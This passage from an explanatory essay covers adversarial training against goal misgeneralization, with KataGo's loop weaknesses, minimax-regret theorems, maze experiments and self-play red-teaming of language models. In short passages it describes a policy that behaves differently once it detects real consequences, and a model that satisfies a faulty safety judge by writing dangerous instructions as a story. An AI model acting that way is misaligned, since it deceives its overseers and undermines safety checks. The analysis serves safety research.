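For the network, the variants are much less alike. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments, KataGo's developer described many kinds of cyclic fight. The loop may be large or small, may have a big eye, a small eye or none, and may be racing against another group outside. The stones inside may be alive, dead or undecided. Self-play covers ordinary races between groups fairly well, but loops are rare in it, and what the network learns from ordinary groups doesn't carry over to them. Once an adversary can exploit one or two of the resulting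 flaws, its training does little to push it toward the rest. This is another case of adversary collapse, which also affects attackers trained against language models.

In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a rule of thumb that fails on loops. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But a looped group can survive with two eyes that look false by this rule. People find this strange at first but can usually grasp it after a few examples. The network seems to need examples of many combinations, and it can still fail on one it wasn't trained on.

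The patches seem to have taught KataGo the right answers for many cyclic positions, but not the general idea that would cover the others. It's less clear whether more patches would eventually be enough. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and thought that a large enough collection of attacks might cover the whole class. The obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. The cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape inside the loop every time, perhaps because the defences had left few other shapes that worked.

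### Training against many opponents

If self-play leaves gaps because the program faces only one kind of opponent, more varied opponents might close them. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested this in two much smaller games. They trained an agent against a population of opponents, much as Vinitsky and colleagues had done with simulated robots, then tested it against new adversaries.

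In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid with obstacles and score by hitting each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million time steps lost, on average, to adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million. Training against 80 opponents nearly doubled the steps an adversary needed to beat the agent. But every opponent had to train for as long as the agent did, so the defence took about 80 times the compute of self-play. That may be acceptable if the defending side has far more computing power than any likely attacker, or can limit how often outsiders play against its agent.

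In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. Czempin and Gleave first had to give the players a channel for sending meaningless signals, because they found no successful attack without it. Training against two opponents then made the uninformed player considerably more robust, and training against up to 16 brought no clear further gain. They suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and if they are right, Go could need a great many.

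These results are noisy, with five trained agents per setting and three adversaries against each. With continued training, adversaries in Laser Tag also eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the adversaries' average score fell after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the longest runs. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training is less stable against self-play agents, which would make those agents look safer than they are.

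### Whether Go programs have since become robust

Go programs have made progress against known attacks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. It lost 23.91% of games to the original cyclic adversary, compared with 70.44% for a similar network with only convolutional layers. Each network played 720 games, all starting from openings in 24 published games, with a circular pattern already on the board. Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a fresh adversary against the new network. This matters because Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but 78% to a retrained one, despite searching far more.

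KataGo gained a transformer network in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but gives no results against adversaries. A few months earlier, Wu had said in the Go Magic interview that, thanks to the added examples, KataGo now correctly judged the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved" because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position.

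### A failure of skill

KataGo appears to be trying to win these games but misjudging the position. Its search favours moves that the network predicts will win, and in these games the prediction is wrong. More search generally reduces the losses, as expected if the program has the right objective but needs to look further ahead. If it were skilfully pursuing another goal, there would be no particular reason for extra search to make it win more.

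Wang and colleagues also found signs of the error inside the network. They compared its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether a group formed a loop. The activity differed strongly in a few places at one layer, and adversarial training changed the activity in those same places. This suggests that the training altered how the network processes loops, though it doesn't fully explain the mistake.

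The gift attack more closely resembles goal misgeneralization. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network receives information about this rule as an input, but Wu found that changing the rule did not change its predictions in these positions, probably because the rule almost never affects the result of ordinary games. Similarly, the CoinRun agent could ignore the coin's position in training without losing reward. But KataGo's network failed to learn a fact about how to win, and winning remained the aim.

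The Go results therefore don't directly test whether an adversary can correct an objective, but they do show that training against one can strengthen a skill in the situations the adversary produced and leave it weak in closely related ones. An adversary meant to correct a proxy goal could fail in the same way if it found only a few of the levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. Goals might still be easier to correct than play in cyclic fights, which requires exact counting in a huge number of combinations. The CoinRun agent, for example, needed only a small share of altered levels to correct its goal.

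## What minimax training guarantees about goals

The robot and Go experiments didn't test whether an adversary can correct a goal, but a mathematical argument can show when it should. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares training an agent to maximize its average return over a fixed mix of levels with training it to minimize its regret in the worst level an adversary can choose. The paper proves that the first method can leave an agent pursuing a proxy goal, and that the second can't if several assumptions hold.

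### Levels that separate two goals

The main example is a mouse in a maze. The intended goal is to reach a piece of cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner, where the cheese nearly always lies.

Write V(π, θ) for the expected return, by the intended goal, of a policy π in a level θ. The regret of π in that level, where π′ can be any policy, is then:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

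A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best intended return by more than C. The definition doesn't require all such policies to fall short, because a mouse on its way to the corner might run over the cheese by chance. If walls cut off the cheese, the maze is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, since every policy earns zero intended return.

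Goal misgeneralization becomes a danger when distinguishing levels are rare in training and common in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the share of distinguishing levels α in training and β in use, with β larger than α.

### The mouse that always goes to the corner

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, however long it takes, and 0 otherwise. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes, and somewhere off the route to the corner in the other 1%. One mouse always goes to the corner. Two others go for the cheese, but one of them is clumsy and gets lost 2% of the time in any maze.

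| | Corner mouse | Clumsy cheese-seeker | Perfect cheese-seeker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return with cheese in the corner | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Return with cheese elsewhere | 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Average return in training | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Worst-case regret | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

The corner mouse averages 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 in training, which beats the clumsy cheese-seeker's 0.98. The corner mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't, so its worst-case regret is 1, the maximum possible. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after training, the corner mouse's average drops to 0.1, while the clumsy cheese-seeker still gets 0.98.

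Real training rarely finds the best policy. Suppose it can produce any policy within 0.02 of the best value of whatever it optimizes. Then training that maximizes average return can produce any of these three mice, but training that minimizes worst-case regret can't produce the corner mouse.

### The two theorems

The first theorem generalizes the failure of average return. It assumes rewards are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1, and ε is the optimization error, which was 0.02 for the mice. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment. That policy's deployment return, measured by the intended goal, is more than β × C below the best possible.

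The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and does badly on the intended goal wherever it can without sacrificing the proxy. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of training, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

This theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not how likely training is to find it. Longer training can help by reducing ε, but the rarer the distinguishing levels are, the smaller ε has to be. The alternative is to make those levels more common, as Langosco and colleagues did in CoinRun.

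Under the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable has a return within ε of the best possible on every mix of levels from the level space (the set of all levels the adversary can choose). This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so one policy could in principle be optimal in every level, which makes the lowest achievable worst-case regret 0. The trained policy's regret is therefore at most ε in every level, and so is its average regret on any mix.

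The proxy goal doesn't appear in this proof, so the result holds for any proxy, even an unknown one. The result also covers skill, because a mouse that gets lost has high regret too. Low worst-case regret therefore gives both skill robustness and objective robustness within the level space. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that a policy stays within ε of the best return on every mix only if its worst-case regret is at most ε.

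The two theorems differ in how the error ε can be spread across levels. With average return, a policy can lose all its return in a few rare levels, but with worst-case regret, it can lose no more than ε in any level. A proxy that reduces return by less than ε in every level can still remain after training, as a mild overvaluing of shields might in Shah and colleagues' grid world.

Neither theorem shows that training will reach the policies it describes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) includes a related guarantee that the agent can solve every solvable level if it and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing its own. That guarantee doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium either, and the robot experiments showed that adversarial training can cycle or diverge instead.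 In grid-world experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, regret-based training usually, but not always, resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training.

### Regret compared with worst-case return

The original robot adversary minimized the agent's return. In the mazes so far, doing that would also have exposed the corner mouse, whose worst-case return is 0, compared with 0.98 and 1 for the two cheese-seekers.

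If the level space also includes a maze in which walls cut off the cheese, every mouse earns 0 there. All three mice then have a worst-case return of 0, as does a mouse that never moves, so maximizing worst-case return no longer rules any of them out. Every mouse's regret in the new maze is also 0, because the best possible return there is 0. The worst-case regrets are therefore still 1, 0.02 and 0, and minimizing worst-case regret still rules out the corner mouse.

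The impossible maze is also useless for training. An adversary that minimizes return can keep presenting it, just as Huang and colleagues' adversary learned to block the highway lane. In most of the settings where Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such adversaries, about 80% of the mazes stored for training were unsolvable.

Removing the impossible mazes wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose later rewards count for less, and one maze is so long that even the best mouse gets only 0.3. The worst-case return can then never exceed 0.3, so the mouse has no incentive to get more than 0.3 in any other maze. A mouse that wastes time in the corner before fetching the cheese could still be optimal by this standard.

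Choosing the policy with the best worst case is an old rule in decision theory, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald. Leonard Savage proposed minimizing the worst-case regret instead. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) applied Savage's rule to the automatic design of training levels. In one of its examples, the first policy earns 0 in both of two levels, while the second earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Wald's rule selects the first policy, whose worst score is 0 rather than −1, while Savage's selects the second, whose worst-case regret is 1 rather than 100.

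Another of their examples shows that maximizing average return can select a bad policy even with no optimization error. One policy earns 75 in each of five levels. Five others each earn 100 in four levels and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. If 75 counts as success and 0 as failure, only the first policy always succeeds. But when the five levels are equally common, it averages 75 and the others average 80. For any other mix, at least one of the others still averages 80 or more. The first policy has the lowest worst-case regret of the six, at 25 rather than 100.

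Dennis and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose outcomes divide into successes and failures, and the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then any policy that minimizes worst-case regret does too.

### When the assumptions fail

The second theorem covers only the levels that the adversary can choose. If the adversary can move the walls but not the cheese, the cheese is in the corner of every maze it builds, and a mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret in all of them. Minimax regret then does not favor a mouse that seeks the cheese over one that seeks the corner.

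Researchers can enlarge the level space. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write whole training environments as computer programs. Programs can in principle express any environment that a computer can simulate, but the model may not write the ones that matter. The problem is harder if an agent can tell training from real use. No training level has real consequences, so a policy that behaves differently when it detects that the consequences are real can still have zero regret throughout training.

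It must also be possible to train in the distinguishing levels. Someone might be able to describe a situation, such as an opportunity to do serious and irreversible damage, but not be able to stage it safely or convincingly. If no distinguishing level is available before deployment, the missing information has to come from some other method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention one possibility, which is to have the agent ask an expert when it is somewhere unfamiliar.

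The assumption that the reward is correct in rare levels may be the hardest to satisfy. Suppose that in one maze in 10,000, a fault makes the mouse receive a reward of 1 for reaching the corner instead of the cheese. In ordinary training, the fault hardly matters because a cheese-seeker loses only 0.0001 on average. But its regret in that maze, measured by the faulty reward, is 1, so a regret-maximizing adversary will keep presenting the maze until the mouse learns to go to the corner there. If the mouse can recognise faulty mazes, the damage may be limited to them. The adversary amplifies reward errors just as it amplifies distinguishing levels, because it can't distinguish between the two. In SPADE, the model that designs an environment also writes its reward function, so it can introduce such errors too.

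Sometimes nobody can supply the right reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can measure temperature, rain and wind but not sunshine, so their feedback on a question about sunshine can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining. When they judge correctly, an honest answer gets the same reward as the answer they would rate as true. The paper proves that training based only on feedback about behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even if all the training feedback is correct. Minimax regret doesn't solve this problem, because the two kinds of answer differ only when the developers are mistaken, and then the reward favours the wrong answer.

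The proof of the second theorem also assumed that the agent can see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what may happen when it can't. Some mazes are T-shaped, with the goal in the left or the right arm, and the agent can't see which. It gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for failing. An agent that guesses averages 0, so its regret is 1, and no policy can do better in both versions. The other mazes are ordinary ones with a reward of 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps presenting T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

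Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended their theorem to such cases by adding a term to ε. The term is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest regret achievable in the levels the agent meets in use. If those levels are all ordinary mazes, the term is 1 − 0 = 1. The limit on the agent's loss is then 1 + ε, but an agent can lose at most 0.9 in these mazes, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Beukman and colleagues address this by fixing the agent's behaviour in the T-mazes once it can't improve there, minimizing the worst-case regret over the remaining levels, and repeating.

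### How good the adversary has to be

The theorem also covers imperfect adversaries. If the adversary always finds levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the bound loosens from ε to ε + η. But η has to hold for every policy that training might produce, including misguided ones. An adversary that has only found mazes with cheese in the corner falls short of the worst regret by 1 against the corner mouse. That leaves no guarantee, even if the adversary is excellent at finding mazes in which other mice get lost.

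Finding high-regret levels is difficult partly because measuring regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by training a second agent in the same levels and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's. At equilibrium, the first agent does at least as well as the second in every level, but this is a weak guarantee if the second agent performs poorly. If both mice head for the corner, the estimated regret is 0 in exactly the mazes where the true regret is 1. Another common estimate compares the agent's current return with its highest past return in that level, which also gives 0 if the agent has never reached the cheese there. SPADE compares the agent's return with and without a hint. A hint that revealed the cheese's position could show that the corner mouse has high regret, but only if the mouse used the hint.

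In practice, estimates of regret have often been poor. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the commonly used estimates tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret, so agents spent much of their training in levels they had already mastered. The researchers instead chose levels by "learnability", which *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) defines as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. This score is highest, at 0.25, for levels the agent solves half the time.

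That is a sensible way to teach a skill, but it could work badly for goals. The corner mouse never gets cheese that lies elsewhere, so p and the learnability of those mazes are both 0. If the mouse found the cheese by chance 5% of the time, learnability would be 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, while regret would be 0.95. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in relation to goal misgeneralization.

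They also see a reason for optimism, since AI systems should become better adversaries as they become more capable. The Go results are a reason for some caution, because the adversaries used in training missed serious weaknesses, and more capable ones could do the same.

### An equilibrium theorem for language models

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar theorem for language models. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker writes a prompt and the defender replies. A reward model then scores the exchange −1 if the reply is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. By the theorem, if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the reward model will rate the defender's reply to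 every possible prompt as safe.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt still gets an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average score down to −1, the lowest possible. At equilibrium the attacker must already do at least that well, so the average score must be −1. But the defender could then raise the average to at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so the two weren't at equilibrium.

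The premise is that a refusal scores 0, as a safe but unhelpful reply. The defender can always refuse, so no prompt forces it to be unsafe, and worst-case return is therefore good enough here. It wasn't good enough for the mouse because every mouse failed when the cheese was walled off.

The basic theorem does not guarantee that the model will be helpful. There may be prompts for which no safe reply scores higher than a refusal. If the attacker sends only those prompts, the defender cannot score above 0, so a defender that refuses everything, and is therefore safe but useless, is also at equilibrium.

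To prevent this, Liu and colleagues also had the attacker write harmless prompts that look harmful, and penalized the defender for refusing them. This changes the premise, since a refusal may now be penalized. The defender gets h for a harmless reply and −h for an unsafe one, plus f for refusing or answering as appropriate and −f for failing to. An unsafe reply therefore scores at most f − h, and a refusal scores at least h − f. If h is larger than f, refusing everything scores higher than any unsafe reply, so the proof still works.

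Liu and colleagues also describe the ban on refusing harmless prompts as a constraint on which defenders are allowed, and write that the theorem applies unchanged. But their proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which a strict ban would exclude. The proof would then need a different fallback, such as a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely. That is a stronger assumption, because such a defender must tell the two apart.

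Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. In their experiments, some attacks still succeeded after training. The theorem also allows the attacker to use any prompt, while the attacker they trained only rewrote prompts from a fixed collection and earned a reward for preserving their intent.

Even at an exact equilibrium, "safe" means only that the judge gives a non-negative score. Suppose the judge rates dangerous instructions as safe when they are written as a story. Writing the story doesn't lower the defender's reward, and asking for it doesn't raise the attacker's, so the equilibrium can include this behaviour. If the intended goal is to be safe and the proxy goal is to satisfy the judge, the distinguishing levels are the prompts on which the judge is wrong. A model that pursued only the proxy goal would still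 satisfy the theorem. Training on more of those prompts with the same judge wouldn't correct the model, because the reward is wrong there too. A better judge would make fewer such mistakes, but the theorem doesn't limit how many remain.

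## Grid-world experiments in which a goal can be learned wrongly

A policy with low worst-case regret can't be pursuing a harmful proxy goal, but training may never find such a policy. To see how close training comes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games, each with a proxy goal known in advance, and compared ordinary training with training on levels chosen for high regret. Unlike the robot and Go experiments, these games test an agent's objective directly.

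### Three games and their proxy goals

All three games take place on a 13-by-13 grid, where each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. A mouse moves one square at a time for up to 128 steps, and it can see the whole maze.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
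| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The dish game ends when the mouse reaches either object, so a mouse that heads for the dish usually misses cheese that lies elsewhere. The researchers made the dish more conspicuous by marking its position in six identical layers of the network's input, compared with one layer for the cheese. Without the extra layers, nothing would lead the network to favour one object over the other.

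In keys and chests, the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. When there are 3 keys and 10 chests, every key is useful, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake loses little reward. When there are 10 keys and 3 chests, that mouse makes long detours for keys it will never use. The goals of opening chests and collecting keys match only approximately in the ordinary levels, because the best order for collecting things depends on the layout.

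Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels. A low score there could come from pursuing the proxy goal or from a lack of skill. The agents that scored badly still did well in ordinary levels, so they had kept their skills. In the distinguishing levels, they kept reaching the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, which showed that they were using those skills for the proxy goal.

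### How each method chooses levels

The standard method was domain randomization, which here drew a new batch of levels from a fixed mix in each training cycle and then discarded them.

One of the adversarial methods was a form of prioritized level replay (PLR), which keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two cycles out of three, it draws new levels from the same fixed mix and has the agent play them without learning, to estimate its regret in each. Levels with high enough regret replace others in the store. In the remaining cycles, the agent trains on levels from the store, mostly those with the highest regret, and PLR updates the estimates. Once the agent masters a level, its regret there falls and the level drops out. PLR's original purpose was to teach skills faster. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) found that the method moved agents on to progressively harder levels, although it had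 no information about their difficulty.

The other adversarial method, ACCEL, also edits levels. After each training cycle, it makes 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just trained on and keeps the edited versions in which the agent's estimated regret is high. In the main experiments, an edit could, for example, add or remove a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but it couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. ACCEL could still make many variants of a distinguishing level it had already found.

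Neither method uses a learned adversary in the strict sense, because neither trains a network to build levels. Liu and colleagues explain in their SPADE paper that PLR replaced the learned adversary with a store of levels. The experiments therefore test how selecting levels for high regret affects an agent's goal, but not whether a network could learn to make that selection. Training one to do so could bring back the instability seen with robots.

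Both methods need a measure of regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two. The first, a common estimate, subtracts the agent's current average return in a level from its highest past return there. The second, an exact measure, replaces the highest past return with the best possible return, which a separate algorithm calculates. If the shortest path to the cheese has d steps, the best possible return is 0.999 raised to the power d − 1. For keys and chests, the algorithm compares 21,600 orders of collecting them. Few real tasks allow such a calculation, so the exact measure stands in for a better estimator than researchers now have.

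### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Agents trained with domain randomization began to pursue the proxy goal when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of training in the corner game and in keys and chests. In the dish game, the threshold was about 1%. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, but hadn't tried smaller positive shares.

In the corner game, both adversarial methods succeeded at a share of 1% with either measure of regret, and some combinations succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust combination, resisting goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was generally the least robust of the adversarial combinations.

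A run in the corner game had about 6,100 training cycles of 256 levels each, or about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, domain randomization gave the agent about 16,000 of them, and the agent still learned to go to the corner. When the share was 1 in 100,000, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 new ones in the whole run. With exact regret, it gave them high scores, replayed them and made variants of them, which was enough to teach the agent to seek the cheese.

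The adversarial methods used more computing time, at about 80 minutes a run compared with 40 for domain randomization. But domain randomization didn't catch up when it was trained for longer. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended its training from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, the extra training helped little, and most of the adversarial methods had done better within 200 million steps.

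The thresholds also depend on how noticeable the proxy is. When only one input layer marked the dish, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Adding layers made domain randomization much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents but had little effect on the adversarial methods. The 1% and 10% figures therefore apply to these games and networks, and another system could need a much larger or smaller share.

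Adversaries that chose levels where agents earned low return stored mostly unsolvable mazes, and the agents trained against them failed even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Why the adversaries sometimes failed

PLR can replay only the levels it has already drawn. If distinguishing levels are very rare, few or none enter the store, and PLR can't find the missing ones even with a perfect measure of regret. ACCEL had the same problem in the main experiments when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, because its edits couldn't create any.

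Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed this restriction in another version of ACCEL. The last edit to each level moved the cheese to a random square or, in keys and chests, randomly made either keys or chests scarce. This version filled its store with distinguishing levels and succeeded even when the original mix had none. It worked with both estimated and exact regret.

It's hard to say how much of that success came from selecting for regret. Putting the cheese on a random square produces mostly distinguishing levels without any selection, and domain randomization also works when training consists of such levels. The result does show that an adversary can correct a goal that the original levels leave undetermined, provided it can edit the relevant part of the level. The researchers had to let the edits move the cheese, though someone could make that choice without knowing that the agent would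 otherwise learn to go to the corner.

Errors in estimating regret caused a different failure in keys and chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance, and its highest past return is below the best possible return.

Suppose a mouse that hoards keys opens 1 of 3 chests in a distinguishing level and has never done better there. Ignoring the small discount for time, the best possible return is 3, so its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0. In an ordinary level with 3 keys and 10 chests, the same mouse opens 2 chests on average and has once opened 3 by luck. Its true regret there is 1, and the estimate is 3 − 2 = 1. An adversary using the estimate therefore keeps the ordinary level and discards the distinguishing level, which would have corrected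 the mouse. ACCEL then makes the problem worse by filling the store with variants of the ordinary level.

More recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses evidence that estimates of regret become noisy when rewards are sparse. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes an estimate based on the agent's own predictions of future reward as it moves through a level, and reports better results with it. This estimate might be less useful for correcting goals. A mouse that has learned to expect reward only in the corner may predict none from cheese elsewhere, so the estimate could miss the same regret as one based on the mouse's behaviour.

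To look for gaps that even successful training could leave, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each setting in the corner game in 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained with stronger adversaries or more distinguishing levels generally found the cheese in more positions. Some still failed to get it when it was on certain squares, much as gaps remained in KataGo's play.

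### How corner-seeking gives way to cheese-seeking

Researchers have also used the corner game to watch a proxy goal form and disappear during training without an adversary. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. In one set of runs, the cheese was on a random square in 60% of levels and in the corner in the rest.

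Training usually passed through three phases, with rapid changes between them. In the first, the mouse moved up or left at random, whatever it saw. In the second, it took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it could. In the third, it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was.

Elliott and colleagues explain this order with a theory of an idealized learner, which favours the kind of policy with the lowest value of

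n × G + λ × log n

Here n is the number of episodes the learner has seen, G is the policy's average regret, and λ measures the complexity of the network's solution. When n is small, complexity matters more, so training favors a simple policy even if its regret is high. As n grows, regret outweighs complexity. The measured complexity rose as the theory predicts, from about 28 in the first phase to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

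The formula also suggests why rare distinguishing levels delay the change from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking. Cheese-seeking has no regret, so the idealized learner switches to it once n × G for corner-seeking exceeds the difference in complexity times log n. If distinguishing levels become 100 times rarer, the average regret of corner-seeking falls by the same factor, and the change comes more than 100 times later. An adversary that makes those levels more common would make the change come sooner. This is a rough guide, because real training doesn't work exactly like the idealized learner. Agents skipped the corner-seeking phase when later rewards were discounted less and the cheese was on a random square in at least 60% of levels.

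In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (May 2026) looked for the levels that help a mouse move on from the corner. They calculated how the complexity of each part of the network would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common. During the first phase, one small group of positions stood out, in which the cheese was right next to the corner and the mouse started along the wall on the other side of the corner.

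The researchers then trained new agents without those positions. Of 100 runs, 67 reached the cheese-seeking phase, compared with 96 of 105 in normal training. Removing the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner had no significant effect, and 89 of 100 runs reached the phase. The positions near the top left corner may matter because a mouse that goes to the corner ends up beside the cheese, where one stray step earns the reward.

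An adversary that selects levels for high regret may miss the ones that are easiest to learn from. If a mouse never reaches the cheese, its regret is the full return it could have earned, which depends on the mouse's distance from the cheese, not on whether the cheese is near the corner. Selecting for regret would therefore not particularly favor the helpful levels, where the cheese is near the corner.

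The same study looked for traces of corner-seeking in agents that had learned to seek the cheese. The agents' networks seemed at first to use a simpler procedure for positions where going to the corner had already worked. To test this, Elliott and colleagues measured how large an artificial change to the network's activity was needed to turn the mouse away from the cheese. If the simpler procedure was left over from corner-seeking, agents that had skipped that phase should have shown a smaller difference between directions, but they showed a larger one, averaging 0.193 compared with 0.111 soon after cheese-seeking began. The experiments therefore give no clear evidence that the old goal survives in the network.

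### From small mazes to larger systems

Practice explains most of the successes in the mazes. The test levels came from the same generator as the rare distinguishing levels in training, so an adversary that found and repeated those levels prepared the agent for the test. The result is useful because the adversary found the levels from regret alone, without being told the proxy goal. It is weaker evidence that the agent had learned a goal it would pursue in unfamiliar situations.

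Another experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues comes closer to testing that. In the training mazes, they placed the cheese only within a square region around the top left corner, and varied the region's size. They tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region. The adversarial methods succeeded in some cases, so some agents apparently learned to seek cheese outside the region where it had appeared in training.

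These appear to be the only experiments so far that directly test adversarial level design against goal misgeneralization. Other work on level design has mostly aimed at skill, though it extends the method to richer settings. For example, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a system that chooses a level and another player together, searching for the pair that gives the agent the highest regret. Such an adversary could in principle expose proxy goals that appear only with particular partners, like following the wrong bot in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

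The mazes are unusually easy for the adversary. The reward is correct in every level, the agent sees everything relevant, and a computer can work out the best possible return. The open grid has only 14,520 possible starting positions, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly. They leave open whether the same phases appear when an agent faces many more situations or can't observe everything. In a large system, distinguishing situations could also be much rarer than 1 in 100,000, and a search that relies on chance to find them would then need far more than 1.6 million levels.

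The adversaries in the mazes chose levels from the beginning of training, and this timing could matter too. Brown and Young found that a goal learned earlier can make a new one harder to learn. When they trained maze agents on a second object that shared a feature with the first, such as its colour, the agents came to value that feature more. The agents also valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have if the two objects had nothing in common. An agent that already relies on a proxy might similarly be slow to learn the intended goal if pursuing the proxy still earns some of the reward in the adversary's levels.

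## Image classifiers: adversarial training and misleading features

In the mazes, an adversary that could place the cheese away from the corner could correct a goal. The best-known form of adversarial training, which comes from image classification, gives the adversary much less freedom. A network learns to name what a picture shows, and the adversary may only make small changes to the pictures.

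### Training on altered pictures

Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier misname a picture that it had named correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the standard defence as a minimax problem:

min over classifiers of the average over pictures of [ max over allowed changes δ of error(picture + δ) ]

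The adversary can change each picture only up to a limit. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's error, alters the picture slightly to raise the error, trims the change if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. The classifier then trains on the altered picture with the original, correct label. This isn't a learned adversary in the strict sense, because no second network learns to attack, but like one, it searches for the worst case within a limit.

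Three kinds of budget are common. A per-pixel budget (ℓ∞) limits the largest change to any one pixel. A distance budget (ℓ2) limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a sum budget (ℓ1) limits the total size of the changes. If a classifier's error on a picture stays low under the worst allowed change, no attack within the budget can fool it on that picture, but changes outside the budget still might.

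### Birds and their backgrounds

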